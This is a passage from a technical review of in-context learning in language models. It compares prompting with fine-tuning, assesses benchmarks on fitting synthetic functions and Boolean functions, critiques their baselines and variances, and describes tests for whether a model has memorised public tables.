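- **Stability.** GPT-J, another open language model, kept roughly the same ability to learn from a prompt over a stretch of pretraining in which its weights changed steadily. The ability therefore doesn't depend on one special set of weights.

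The objection about zeros is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used for the network's internal vectors. Rotating those coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the attention layer computes. Standard softmax attention may also solve the problem of step size, because it takes averages and so automatically divides by roughly the number of examples. Still, the objections show that the construction can't be applied to a language model without changes.

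### Direct tests on language models

Two equivalent algorithms must respond in the same way to reordering the examples. Shen and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-7B, using eight labelled news stories in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied considerably more with the order of examples in the prompt than with their order in fine-tuning, even with fine-tuning methods that process examples in sequence. This rules out an exact equivalence, but the model could still be doing something like gradient descent while giving too much weight to certain positions.

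They then gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, where earlier work suggested an internal learner might be. For each test item, they compared the model's ten most likely tokens. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

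This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates and numbers of passes.

Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning on the same few examples. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512. The latter was comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may identify a familiar task from the examples and use what it learned about that task in training. Such retrieval would help more with sorting news than with predicting outputs from an unfamiliar table.

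*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the main evidence for the claim about real models. Dai and colleagues had reported that prompting and fine-tuning change a language model's internal states in similar directions, as measured by the cosine between the two changes. The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

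Deutch and colleagues found that the measure can give a positive score to pure noise, because Dai and colleagues rescaled the states to the same length before subtracting. Let z be the state without examples, and suppose that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each with squared length 3|z|². Both new states have length 2|z|. After rescaling, the two changes are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. They share the term −z, so their cosine is

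|z|² / (2|z| × 2|z|) = 1/4

The average score for real prompting and fine-tuning on this measure was only 0.19.

Without the rescaling, a trained model averaged about 0.09 on the five datasets used to test both it and an untrained model. The untrained model, which can't learn from a prompt at all, had the same average. On a corrected measure of changes in attention, the trained model averaged somewhat higher, at 0.22 against 0.15.

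Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a mismatch. In fine-tuning, the update to each layer depends on information passed back from later layers, but information flows only forwards when a network processes a prompt. They designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns without information from later ones, and it resembled prompting more closely. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for internal states and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention, which is still low.

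Both papers mainly test whether prompting resembles fine-tuning the model's weights. A language model could instead fit a small internal model, with coefficients held in its activations, as the networks in the previous section seem to do. Shen and colleagues looked in only two places where such a model might be, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible place. So there is little evidence that prompting implicitly fine-tunes the model, but language models may still compute something like a regression.

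### A prompt as a change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effect of a prompt is mathematically equivalent to a change in the weights. The result applies to standard transformers and doesn't require the simplified attention used in earlier proofs.

In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a feedforward layer, whose first operation is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, and a_C the output when the examples are also in the prompt. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result without the examples:

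(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

The smallest such change is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / |a|²

This matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of a single column and a single row. (In blocks where a shortcut carries the input around the layer, the equivalence also requires a change to a vector that the block adds.)

Suppose every quantity is a single number, the weight W is 3, and the attention output is 2 without the examples and 4 with them. With the examples, the layer produces 3 × 4 = 12. Without them, a weight of 6 would give the same result, because 6 × 2 = 12. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding 3 to the weight.

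This calculation does not require the network to have learned anything from the examples. We could replace them with a recipe and find an equivalent weight in the same way. The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as a kind of gradient descent. As tokens are added to the prompt, the equivalent weight moves through a series of values, and each move is a gradient step on some loss. Any series of numbers can be described this way. For example, the move from 3 to 6 is a gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss L(W) = −3W, which has no minimum and contains no outputs or prediction errors. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows from algebra alone.

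Showing that a network minimises a meaningful loss requires evidence that the equivalent weight changes reduce its prediction error. Dherin and colleagues provide some for small transformers trained on linear regression. They compared these changes with those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that the error fell similarly and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. They did not run this comparison on a language model trained on text.

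The equivalent change also depends on the query. Suppose a second query gives attention outputs of 5 without the examples and 6 with them. The layer then produces 18 with the examples, and producing 18 without them would take a weight of 3.6 rather than 6. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. But Dherin and colleagues found that, in a one-layer regression transformer, a single change fitted to many queries could approximate the prompt's effect on new queries.

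This may be harder in language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with a fixed rank-one change to its weights based on the formula. The changed model averaged 13 percent accuracy over six tasks, compared with 89 percent when 16 examples were given in the prompt instead.

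Other fixed changes worked much better. Skianis and Likas had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 edit the small model's weights directly, without gradient descent, and accuracy in the completed runs was 88.5 percent. The typical edit changed only 8,512 of the model's 494 million weights. Claude already knew the tasks, which included translation and naming capitals, so the edits didn't depend only on the 16 examples. But the edits show that a small, fixed change can reproduce most of what a prompt achieves on simple tasks.

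### The same examples by both routes

Skianis and Likas also fine-tuned the small model on the same 16 examples that they used in the prompt. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices to add to them. The table gives accuracy on new items, in percent:

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning, all weights | LoRA |
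|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 93.6 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| Capital of a country | 97.0 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| Past tense | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| English to French | 86.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 |
| Double a number | 80.6 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Add seven to a number | 83.9 | 67.4 | 81.7 |
| Average | 89.3 | 86.5 | 87.9 |

The averages are close, and the fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81 to 83 percent of test items. Most of this agreement is on items that both got right. If two methods with accuracies of 89 and 87 percent made their mistakes independently, they would both be right 77 percent of the time. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models gave the same wrong answer only 13 to 18 percent of the time.

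The two arithmetic tasks are the closest to fitting a function, and their results include large differences that the averages don't show. Fine-tuning was almost perfect at doubling numbers, while prompting was wrong about a fifth of the time. When all weights were trained, fine-tuning did worse than prompting at adding seven, and its accuracy varied a lot between sets of examples. Fine-tuning also had a small advantage, because Skianis and Likas used 30 more labelled items to choose its settings.

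Ghosh and colleagues compared learning in the prompt with training the weights on a task that no model could know from pretraining. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols, such as digits, and gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings as examples. The prompt held fewer examples when the context window was too small. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

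After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning was also better for most models when both methods used the same number of examples, although prompting came close for a few. On strings from slightly altered grammars, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when the grammar was very similar to the original.

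Strings that were hard for a fine-tuned model also tended to be hard for a prompted one, but this correlation weakened as the number of examples grew. Prompting also depended more on the choice of symbols, which would not affect a method that learned only the abstract rules. Prompting did worst with tokens that are rare in pretraining text, even though the grammar was the same.

Prompting works better than fine-tuning when the task is to draw conclusions from facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. One dataset gave each fictional celebrity's name before a description, and the test asked for the name given the description. The model was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong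 after fine-tuning, because it tended to answer with names that had appeared as answers in training.

Prompting also did better on deductions from pairs of statements and, by a smaller margin, on a large set of facts about made-up categories. It barely helped when the model had to infer a category's properties from a single fact about it. Prompting did better in preliminary tests with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, especially with few examples.

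Lampinen and colleagues largely removed the disadvantage of fine-tuning by having the model write out what followed from the facts in its prompt and adding these conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset often did better than prompting. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) has the related aim of making gradient updates to a model behave more like prompting.

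Lampinen and colleagues used only one model, and reversing a statement about a celebrity is very different from estimating a coefficient. Their results are consistent with those of Ghosh and colleagues if prompting is good at using information stated in the text, while fine-tuning is better at extracting a statistical pattern from many examples. Fitting a function to a table of numbers mostly requires finding such a pattern.

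### Categories that the examples barely show

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, compared the two methods on a real table of credit card transactions. They asked two language models with about seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to generate new rows that resembled those in the table. The models were either given zero, one, five or ten real rows in the prompt or trained with LoRA on 10 or 50 percent of the data.

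Pelusi and colleagues compared the distribution of generated values in each column with the real one, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. The "job" column has 494 different labels. Only 0.58 percent of transactions are fraudulent, so a generated set of 10,000 rows with the same fraud rate would contain about 58 frauds.

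| Model and method | Numerical columns (average distance) | Categorical columns (average distance) | Job column (distance) | Frauds in 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rows | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen, 10 rows | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Qwen, LoRA on 10% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 12 |
| Mistral, no rows | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mistral, 10 rows | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mistral, LoRA on 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 5 |

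More examples in the prompt made the numerical columns more realistic on average, but did little for the categorical ones. Neither model generated any fraud cases from a prompt. Fine-tuning with LoRA produced some and, with Qwen, a much better match to the real data overall.

LoRA also had drawbacks. Qwen's generated rows were closer to real rows than real rows were to each other (0.87 times the distance, on average). This may be a sign of memorisation, but a mild one, because at most 0.1 percent of the rows were near-exact copies, no more than when Qwen had ten rows in its prompt. Invalid rows from Mistral were a bigger problem. After LoRA training on 10 percent of the data, 41 percent of its attempts were not valid rows, and after training on 50 percent it produced no valid rows in 1,000 attempts.

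The prompts tested by Pelusi and colleagues contained too little data to support their conclusion that a prompt can't overcome a model's prior about categories, which they attribute to the prompt not changing the weights. Ten rows can show at most ten of the 494 jobs. The most common job accounts for only 0.75 percent of the table, so a method that only reused those ten labels would have a distance of at least 0.925. Ten random rows would have only about a 6 percent chance of including a fraud. LoRA, by contrast, was trained on a tenth or half of the table.

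A lack of data is a weaker explanation for the gender column. With two labels, the distance is the error in each label's share. Qwen's error rose from 13 percentage points with no examples to 44 with ten, while a random sample of ten rows would typically be off by less than 20. Mistral's error rose from almost zero to 30 points. A fixed prior can't explain this, because the models were closer to the truth before they had any examples.

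Generating realistic rows is also a different task from predicting an output. A model that generates rows has to match how common each job is, whereas a model that predicts fraud from a given row only needs to know how the risk varies with the values in that row. It could predict fraud well without being able to reproduce the table. We also can't infer from two models of this size how well much larger models would do with hundreds of rows in the prompt.

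## How language models score on synthetic functions

Function fitting is hard to test with real tables, because they may be in a language model's training data and nobody knows the true relation between their columns. Synthetic functions largely avoid both problems. Experimenters choose a kind of function, compute its outputs for random inputs and put the rows in the prompt of a frozen model.

### Fifty solved rows

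Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, ran this test on twelve language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models of the time. The prompt began with an instruction to give only a best estimate. It then listed 50 solved rows, written as "Feature 0: -2.06" and "Output: -81.93" on separate lines, and a final row with its output left blank. The outputs contained no noise, and the researchers rounded all numbers to two decimals. They repeated each test with 100 random seeds.

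They gave the same rows to conventional methods from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, with default settings. They also included three trivial rules, which predict the average output, the last output or a random earlier output. On linear functions, all twelve language models beat these three rules.

The best-known result is for linear functions of three inputs, only one of which affects the output:

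| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 100, so a typical output had a magnitude of about 40, and even GPT-4's error was fairly small by comparison. Linear regression would have been exact without the rounding. Rounding shifts an input by 0.0025 on average, and multiplying this by the average coefficient of 50 gives an error of 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore about as accurate as possible with the rounded numbers.

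### Weak opponents

Random forest and gradient boosting scored poorly because both combine many decision trees, and a tree predicts a constant within each region of the inputs, so it can only approximate a sloping line with steps. For comparison, consider a method that looks only at the input that matters and copies the output of the row closest to the query on that input. With 50 rows, the closest one would be about 0.06 away on average, which at a slope of 50 gives an error of about 3. Gradient boosting had a slightly smaller error.

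The default settings made other methods less accurate. Scikit-learn's ridge regression applies a penalty by default, although the best penalty for data without noise is zero. With 50 rows, the penalty shrinks each coefficient by about 2 percent, which adds roughly 0.8 to the average error, several times the total error of Claude 3 Opus. The default support vector machine limits the influence of each row to a value far too small for outputs of this size. Its average rank over six kinds of linear function was 44.8, not much better than the 48.5 of always predicting the average output.

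| Method | Average rank on linear functions |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 | 12.8 |
| Ridge regression | 15.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 24.8 |
| Random forest | 31.5 |

So on a linear function, it is much more impressive for a language model to come within 0.02 of linear regression than to outperform a random forest, because a method has to represent a slope to get that close. Claude 3 Opus was among the top three methods whenever only one input mattered, but ranked lower when more did. In an extra test with ten inputs, three of them informative, both random forest and gradient boosting beat it.

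### Curved functions

Vacareanu and colleagues also used three formulas that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced as tests for regression methods. The second of them is

y = √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²)

With the usual ranges of the inputs, this function is close to the product x₂x₃. The fraction is never more than 0.008, so x₄ hardly matters, and x₁ is usually much smaller than x₂x₃. Predicting x₂x₃ alone would give an average error of about 8, on outputs that average nearly 500. Claude 3 Opus had an error of 6.4 and GPT-4 had an error of 32.8. The only conventional method that did better than Claude 3 Opus was linear regression with the squares and products of the inputs, including x₂x₃, added as extra columns.

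Friedman's formulas appear in software libraries and textbooks, so the researchers wrote five new ones. One has a single input between 0 and 100 and describes a rising line with waves:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models, and Claude 3 Opus was the best. But the test suits any method that uses nearby rows, because the waves take more than 30 units to repeat and the 50 examples are about two units apart, so the rows next to the query nearly determine its output. Ordinary linear regression can't represent the waves.

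Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 7.2 on the five new functions, compared with 9.6 for gradient boosting. The reported average and spread imply that Opus ranked first or second on four of the functions and about 30th on the fifth. The fifth was probably a function of two inputs that includes the sine of one and the cosine of the other, each going through more than 15 cycles. Fifty rows are far too few to reveal such a pattern, so it is hard to do better than predicting the average output.

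The language models did worse on two functions computed by neural networks with random weights. Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 17, behind a default nearest-neighbour rule (11) and gradient boosting (8.5). The widest of the small neural networks that the researchers trained on the examples came first both times, but it had the advantage of resembling the function it was fitting, as linear regression does on linear data. The nearest-neighbour rule had no such advantage and still ranked ahead of Claude. This suggests that Claude's success depends on the function having a reasonably simple form, although two functions are a small sample.

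Vacareanu and colleagues compared the language models with 70 versions of the nearest-neighbour rule, which differed in the number of neighbours, the measure of distance and the weighting. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every function in the comparison, so copying neighbours doesn't account for their scores on those functions. The comparison evidently left out the random networks.

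### Regret

A score at 50 examples does not show how quickly a model improves. For this, Vacareanu and colleagues borrowed the idea of regret from online learning, the study of methods that make a series of predictions and learn the right answer after each one. Regret is the total error so far, minus the total error of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight:

R(T) = Σ |ŷₜ − yₜ| − min Σ |f(xₜ) − yₜ|

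Both sums run over the first T predictions, and the minimum is over the fixed rules f that the comparison allows. If these rules include the true function and the data have no noise, the second sum is zero and regret equals the total error.

Regret is sub-linear if it grows more slowly than the number of predictions, T, which means that the average error per prediction approaches zero. For example, if the total error grows like 10√T, the average error is 10/√T, which is 2 after 25 predictions and 1 after 100. If the total grows like log T, the average falls faster.

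The researchers fitted a straight line, a square-root curve and a logarithmic curve to the regret on seven functions. For both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, a sub-linear curve (square-root or logarithmic) fitted best on six of the seven. In a separate test, GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples rose from 20 to 500. Across all the functions and prompt lengths in this test, it beat random forest in 92 percent of cases and gradient boosting in 51 percent.

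Sub-linear regret shows that a model uses the examples, but a model that only copies the nearest row can achieve it too. On smooth, noise-free functions of d inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule's error after t examples shrinks roughly like t^(−1/d), so its total error over T examples grows like log T with one input and like √T with two. The measurements agree with this. For a rule using one neighbour, a logarithmic curve fitted best on the wavy line, which has one input, and a square-root curve fitted best on a linear function of two inputs.

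The better evidence is that Claude 3 Opus's regret grew more slowly than this in some tests. On the same linear function of two inputs, a logarithmic curve fitted its regret best. However, these results come from three runs and a limited number of examples. Theorists define sub-linear regret by what happens as T grows indefinitely, and a curve fitted over such a limited range can't establish that.

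### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

Many of the functions above have short formulas that a model might recognise. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which have no such formulas. The choice of kernel controls how smooth the functions are.

The synthetic functions come from two kernels. The Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged functions that have no slope at any point, and the squared exponential kernel produces very smooth ones. Each kernel has a length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. With a length scale of 1, the correlation between outputs whose inputs are δ apart is exp(−δ) for the jagged functions and exp(−δ²/2) for the smooth ones. For inputs 0.1 apart, these correlations are 0.90 and 0.995.

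The researchers drew 200 functions for each kernel and number of input variables, using length scales of 1 and 8 and one to four variables. For each function, they computed outputs at 50 random inputs between 0 and 29 and added random noise. The model received between 0 and 49 of these input-output pairs as examples and had to predict the output for a new input. The main tests used three open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

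They plotted the average error against the number of examples, alongside two reference curves. The lower curve is the error of Gaussian process regression on the same data. If y is the list of example outputs, it predicts

k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here k* contains the kernel's values between the query and each example, K contains its values between each pair of examples, and σ² is the noise variance. If the kernel and the variances are correct, no method can do better on average. The upper curve shows the expected error of copying the nearest example's output.

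The Qwen-3 models' errors generally came close to the lower curve and were well below the upper one. The two larger models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. Akata and colleagues concluded that the models were fitting complex functions rather than simply recalling earlier outputs.

On jagged or fast-changing functions, the language models sometimes had a lower error than Gaussian process regression, the reference curve. No method can beat the optimal one on average, so either these differences were due to chance or the regression had the wrong settings and the reference curve wasn't optimal.

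### How hard is the nearest-neighbour rule to beat?

The upper curve has a larger problem. According to the paper, the function values and the noise each have a variance of 0.001, so the outputs have a variance of 0.002. The errors of a rule that always predicts zero have the same variance.

The nearest-neighbour rule copies a noisy output and compares it with another noisy output, so it suffers from the noise twice. If the nearest example is at distance d, the variance of its error is

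V(d) = 2(0.001) + 2(0.001) − 2k(d)

The kernel k(d) is at most 0.001, so V(d) is at least 0.002. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore can't do better than always predicting zero, and it does equally well only if the nearest example has exactly the same input as the query.

For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π) times the square root of the variance. The table gives the values for jagged functions of one input with a length scale of 8. The last column shows what they would be if the function's variance were 1 and the noise stayed the same.

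| Prediction rule | Error at the stated variances | Error if the function's variance were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the function exactly | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Always predict zero | 0.0357 | 0.80 |
| Copy the nearest of 49 examples | 0.0363 | 0.19 |
| Copy an unrelated example | 0.050 | 1.13 |

At the stated variances, beating the nearest-neighbour rule shows only that a model doesn't copy the noise in one row. A model could beat the rule by answering with a number near zero or the average of the examples. Even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the error only from 0.036 to 0.025, so it is hard to tell a good method from a bad one.

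Other details cast doubt on whether the experiment used these variances. The analysis of the models' expectations, described below, uses a kernel variance of 1. The reinforcement-learning experiment limits the penalty for a bad answer to 10, which the paper describes as ten times the range of possible outputs, implying a range of about 1. Nearly all outputs would fall within a range of about 0.3 if the variance were 0.002, and about 6 if it were 1.

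The formula for the upper curve is also inconsistent. The supplement correctly takes the square root of V(d) to get the expected error at a given distance, but omits it when averaging over distances. With the stated variances, the printed formula would put the curve at 0.003 or lower. Noise alone would give every method an error of 0.025, so no model could have beaten such a curve, let alone by the wide margin in the results. The published curve must have come from a different formula or different variances.

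If the function's variance was much larger than the noise, the nearest-neighbour rule is a reasonable baseline, and beating it is evidence that the language models do something better than copying. Adding a rule that always predicts zero to the plots would settle this by showing whether the language models' errors are well below that rule's error.

The results for several inputs make this check more important. Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference in error between functions of one input and functions of four, and took this as a sign of the models' ability. But fitting a function should become much harder with more inputs, because the examples are farther apart. With 49 examples of a one-input function, the nearest is about 0.3 units from the query on average. With four inputs, it is typically at least 7 units away, too far to be informative about the faster-changing functions.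 A rule that always predicts zero has the same error for any number of inputs.

Other open models did less well than Qwen-3, so its good results don't hold for open models in general. Of the Llama models, only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The two Mistral models performed very poorly, and the one with 24 billion parameters did worse than the one with 7 billion. Google's Gemma models did better.

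In an earlier experiment, three of the same researchers gave small Llama models up to 199 examples of Matérn functions (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025, *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*). The models improved with more examples, and their errors were significantly lower for smoother functions. The errors all fell below 2, but that is a weak standard. The kernel in the paper gives the function values a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would have an average error of only 0.8 without noise and 0.94 with the most noise.

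### Do the models expect rough functions?

Akata and colleagues also tried to identify Qwen-3's prior. Given the same examples as the language model, each kernel yields a probability distribution for the next output, and they measured how likely the model's answer was under each distribution. On functions of one input, the answers were most likely under the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged functions, and least likely under the squared exponential, which produces smooth ones. Qwen-3's prior therefore appeared to favor rough functions.

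The researchers then found a flaw in this method. Rough kernels make less certain predictions, so their distributions are wider and penalise errors less. Suppose two normal distributions have the same centre, and the model's answer is 0.3 away from it. The log-density at that answer is −3.1 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and −0.2 if it is 0.3, so the wider distribution scores better.

As a check, they replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel, and the analysis still favoured the jagged kernel. The difference in width between the two kernels' distributions can't fully explain this. If the predicting process had the same settings as the smooth process used for scoring, its predictions would be exactly at the centre of the narrower distribution and would score best there. Some of the settings must therefore have differed, which is another reason to want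 the true variances.

Akata and colleagues corrected for width by adding the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every distribution. In some cases, the answers were then more likely under smoother kernels. They still fitted short length scales better than long ones, so the models may expect functions to change quickly. Even without the correction, smoother kernels fitted better when functions had more inputs, and the squared exponential fitted best for functions of three and four inputs, so the claim that language models expect rough functions is weak.

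### Training on smooth functions

The researchers next tested whether further training could change these expectations. They used a form of LoRA to train models on smooth functions of one input with a length scale of 8. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the digits of the correct output. In reinforcement learning, it generated several answers, and those closer to the correct output received higher rewards.

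Both methods lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new functions, towards the level of Gaussian process regression. Their effects on the analysis of expectations differed, as the average log-likelihoods after 2,000 training steps show. The values are for the smooth kernel with a length scale of 8, and higher (less negative) values mean a better match:

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
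|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning improved the match in every case, whereas supervised training made it worse on jagged functions. Akata and colleagues suggest that supervised training overfits to the kind of function in the training data and that reinforcement learning teaches something more general. For the larger model, supervised training also slightly worsened the match on smooth functions, the very kind it had trained on. (The paper's table lists this change as an improvement, but the values before and after training show a decline.)

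A better match could also mean that the model's predictions have become less erratic while its bias toward certain functions has stayed the same. When the researchers trained a Llama model, its answers became more likely under all the kernels, which they attributed to less noise in its predictions. If the variances were as stated, a model could also reduce its error a good deal by learning to answer close to zero. The experiment shows that training on examples of this kind improves predictions, as it did in MachineLearningLM for classification tables, but what the models learned is less clear.

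### Strings of zeros and ones

Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, remove the difficulty of reading numbers from digits. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on two families of Boolean functions. A conjunction outputs 1 only if certain inputs have specified values, for example if the second and seventh inputs are 1 and the sixth is 0. A majority function outputs the more common value among a set of inputs. The prompt asked the model to act as a learning algorithm but did not name the family. Each accuracy estimate used 100 random functions.

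With up to seven inputs, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour rule. With 15 inputs, GPT-4 beat the rule by a small margin and the other two models fell short of it. Matching the rule with seven inputs is a respectable result, but the rule is a much weaker baseline with 15. Seven inputs allow only 128 different rows, so 50 random examples in the prompt have a 96 percent chance of including one that matches the query exactly or differs from it in one position. With 15 inputs, the chance is about 2 percent.

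Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that a model can't have memorised random Boolean functions of seven inputs, since there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. This is fair, but there are far fewer conjunctions. Each input can be required to be 1, required to be 0 or left out, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 conjunctions. A learner that expected a conjunction would need few examples to find the right one. The language models' small lead over nearest neighbours suggests that they weren't making full use of this smaller set of possibilities.

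Transformers trained for the task can do better, though not on every function. On conjunctions of 28 inputs, they were always right on the last of 70 rows, while the nearest-neighbour rule was right 81 percent of the time. They failed on parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of the relevant inputs are 1. With 20 inputs and 140 rows, their accuracy was 51 percent, no better than guessing, although Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, could have found the function from that many examples. Parity is particularly hard for methods that rely on similarity, because changing any one relevant input reverses the output.

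The researchers also attached new input and output layers to the core of GPT-2 and trained only those layers. On conjunctions, this network did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour rule but far worse than a fully trained transformer. On a task whose correct answers followed the nearest-neighbour rule, it became almost perfect, whereas the same network with a random core did little better than guessing. Pretraining on text had therefore given GPT-2 the ability to find the most similar earlier example and use its output, even though the text was not about Boolean functions.

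### Newer models

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 are old models as of 2026, and current models may succeed on the random networks and wider tables where they failed. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, while Vacareanu and colleagues asked for only a number, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) tests reasoning models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, on a related problem, in which the model proposes inputs, receives the function's outputs and has 120 evaluations to find the best value. On two standard test functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, the models gave the exact optimum. In the usual versions of both functions, the optimum is where every input is zero, so a model can find it by recognising the function or by trying round numbers. The paper also tests disguised versions, with remapped inputs and rescaled outputs. Tests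 of prediction from a fixed table need similar precautions when they use familiar formulas, because stronger models can recognise more of them.

### What a low error can rule out

Accuracy alone can rule out some explanations. On the linear functions with one relevant input, copying the nearest row would leave an error of about 3, even if rows were compared only on that input. Claude 3 Opus had an error of 0.14. It also can't have memorized the answers, since the coefficients were new, so it must have estimated something close to a slope from the rows.

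Several methods would do this about equally well. The model could have performed something like least squares on all 50 rows, or drawn a straight line between two rows on either side of the query. It could even have used a single row. Without noise, dividing a large output by its input gives the coefficient almost exactly, and the model can then multiply it by the new input. Claude 3 Opus described a similar procedure for a function of one input, when the prompt allowed it to explain its answer. It estimated the coefficient as 39.8 from two rows and multiplied it by 1.62 to get 64.48.

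Adding noise would help to separate these methods, because a ratio from one row would be unreliable and a method that combined many rows would be more accurate. The noise has to be large enough to make copying a single row inaccurate but small enough to leave a clear pattern. The tests by Vacareanu and colleagues had no noise and, if the stated variances are right, those by Akata and colleagues had as much noise as signal.

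A model's explanation does not reliably describe how it reached its answer. On Friedman's second function, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a linear formula and gave its value as 436.60, close to the correct answer of 434.54, but the formula actually comes to about 3,616. On the wavy line, it fitted a straight line in its explanation and predicted 40.69. When the prompt asked for only a number, it answered 30.91, close to the correct value of 30.86, so that answer must have come from a different calculation.

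## Whether the model has seen the table before

Contamination is a problem again with real tables, because a language model may have seen their outputs in pretraining. This can greatly reduce its error, as a test on share prices shows. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the value of a stock index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. On the NASDAQ, its average error was 0.07 percent for 2020 and 1.30 percent for 2022, a year after its training data ended. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20 percent in 2022. Share prices were volatile in 2020, so calm markets can't explain the low error for that year.

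### Asking the model to recite a table

Bordt and colleagues designed four tests for memorisation. All four rely on the fact that a well-known table usually circulates as one particular text file, with its rows in a fixed order.

- The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks it to continue.
- The row completion test gives it consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next row.
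- The feature completion test gives it a single row with one highly distinctive value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and asks for that value.
- The first token test uses the same prompts as row completion but checks only the first token of the answer. If the file lists its rows in random order, a model that has never seen it can't do better than always guessing the most common first token.

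GPT-4 passed the header test on all six public tables that Bordt and colleagues tried. Its results on the other tests varied much more:

| Table | Rows completed | Distinctive values completed | First tokens correct (best conventional guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | – |
| Iris flowers | 125 of 136 | – | 96% (50%) |
| Wines | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | – |
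| Diabetes patients | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | 38% (25%) |
| California housing | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 | – |
| Adult (US incomes) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 27% (26%) |

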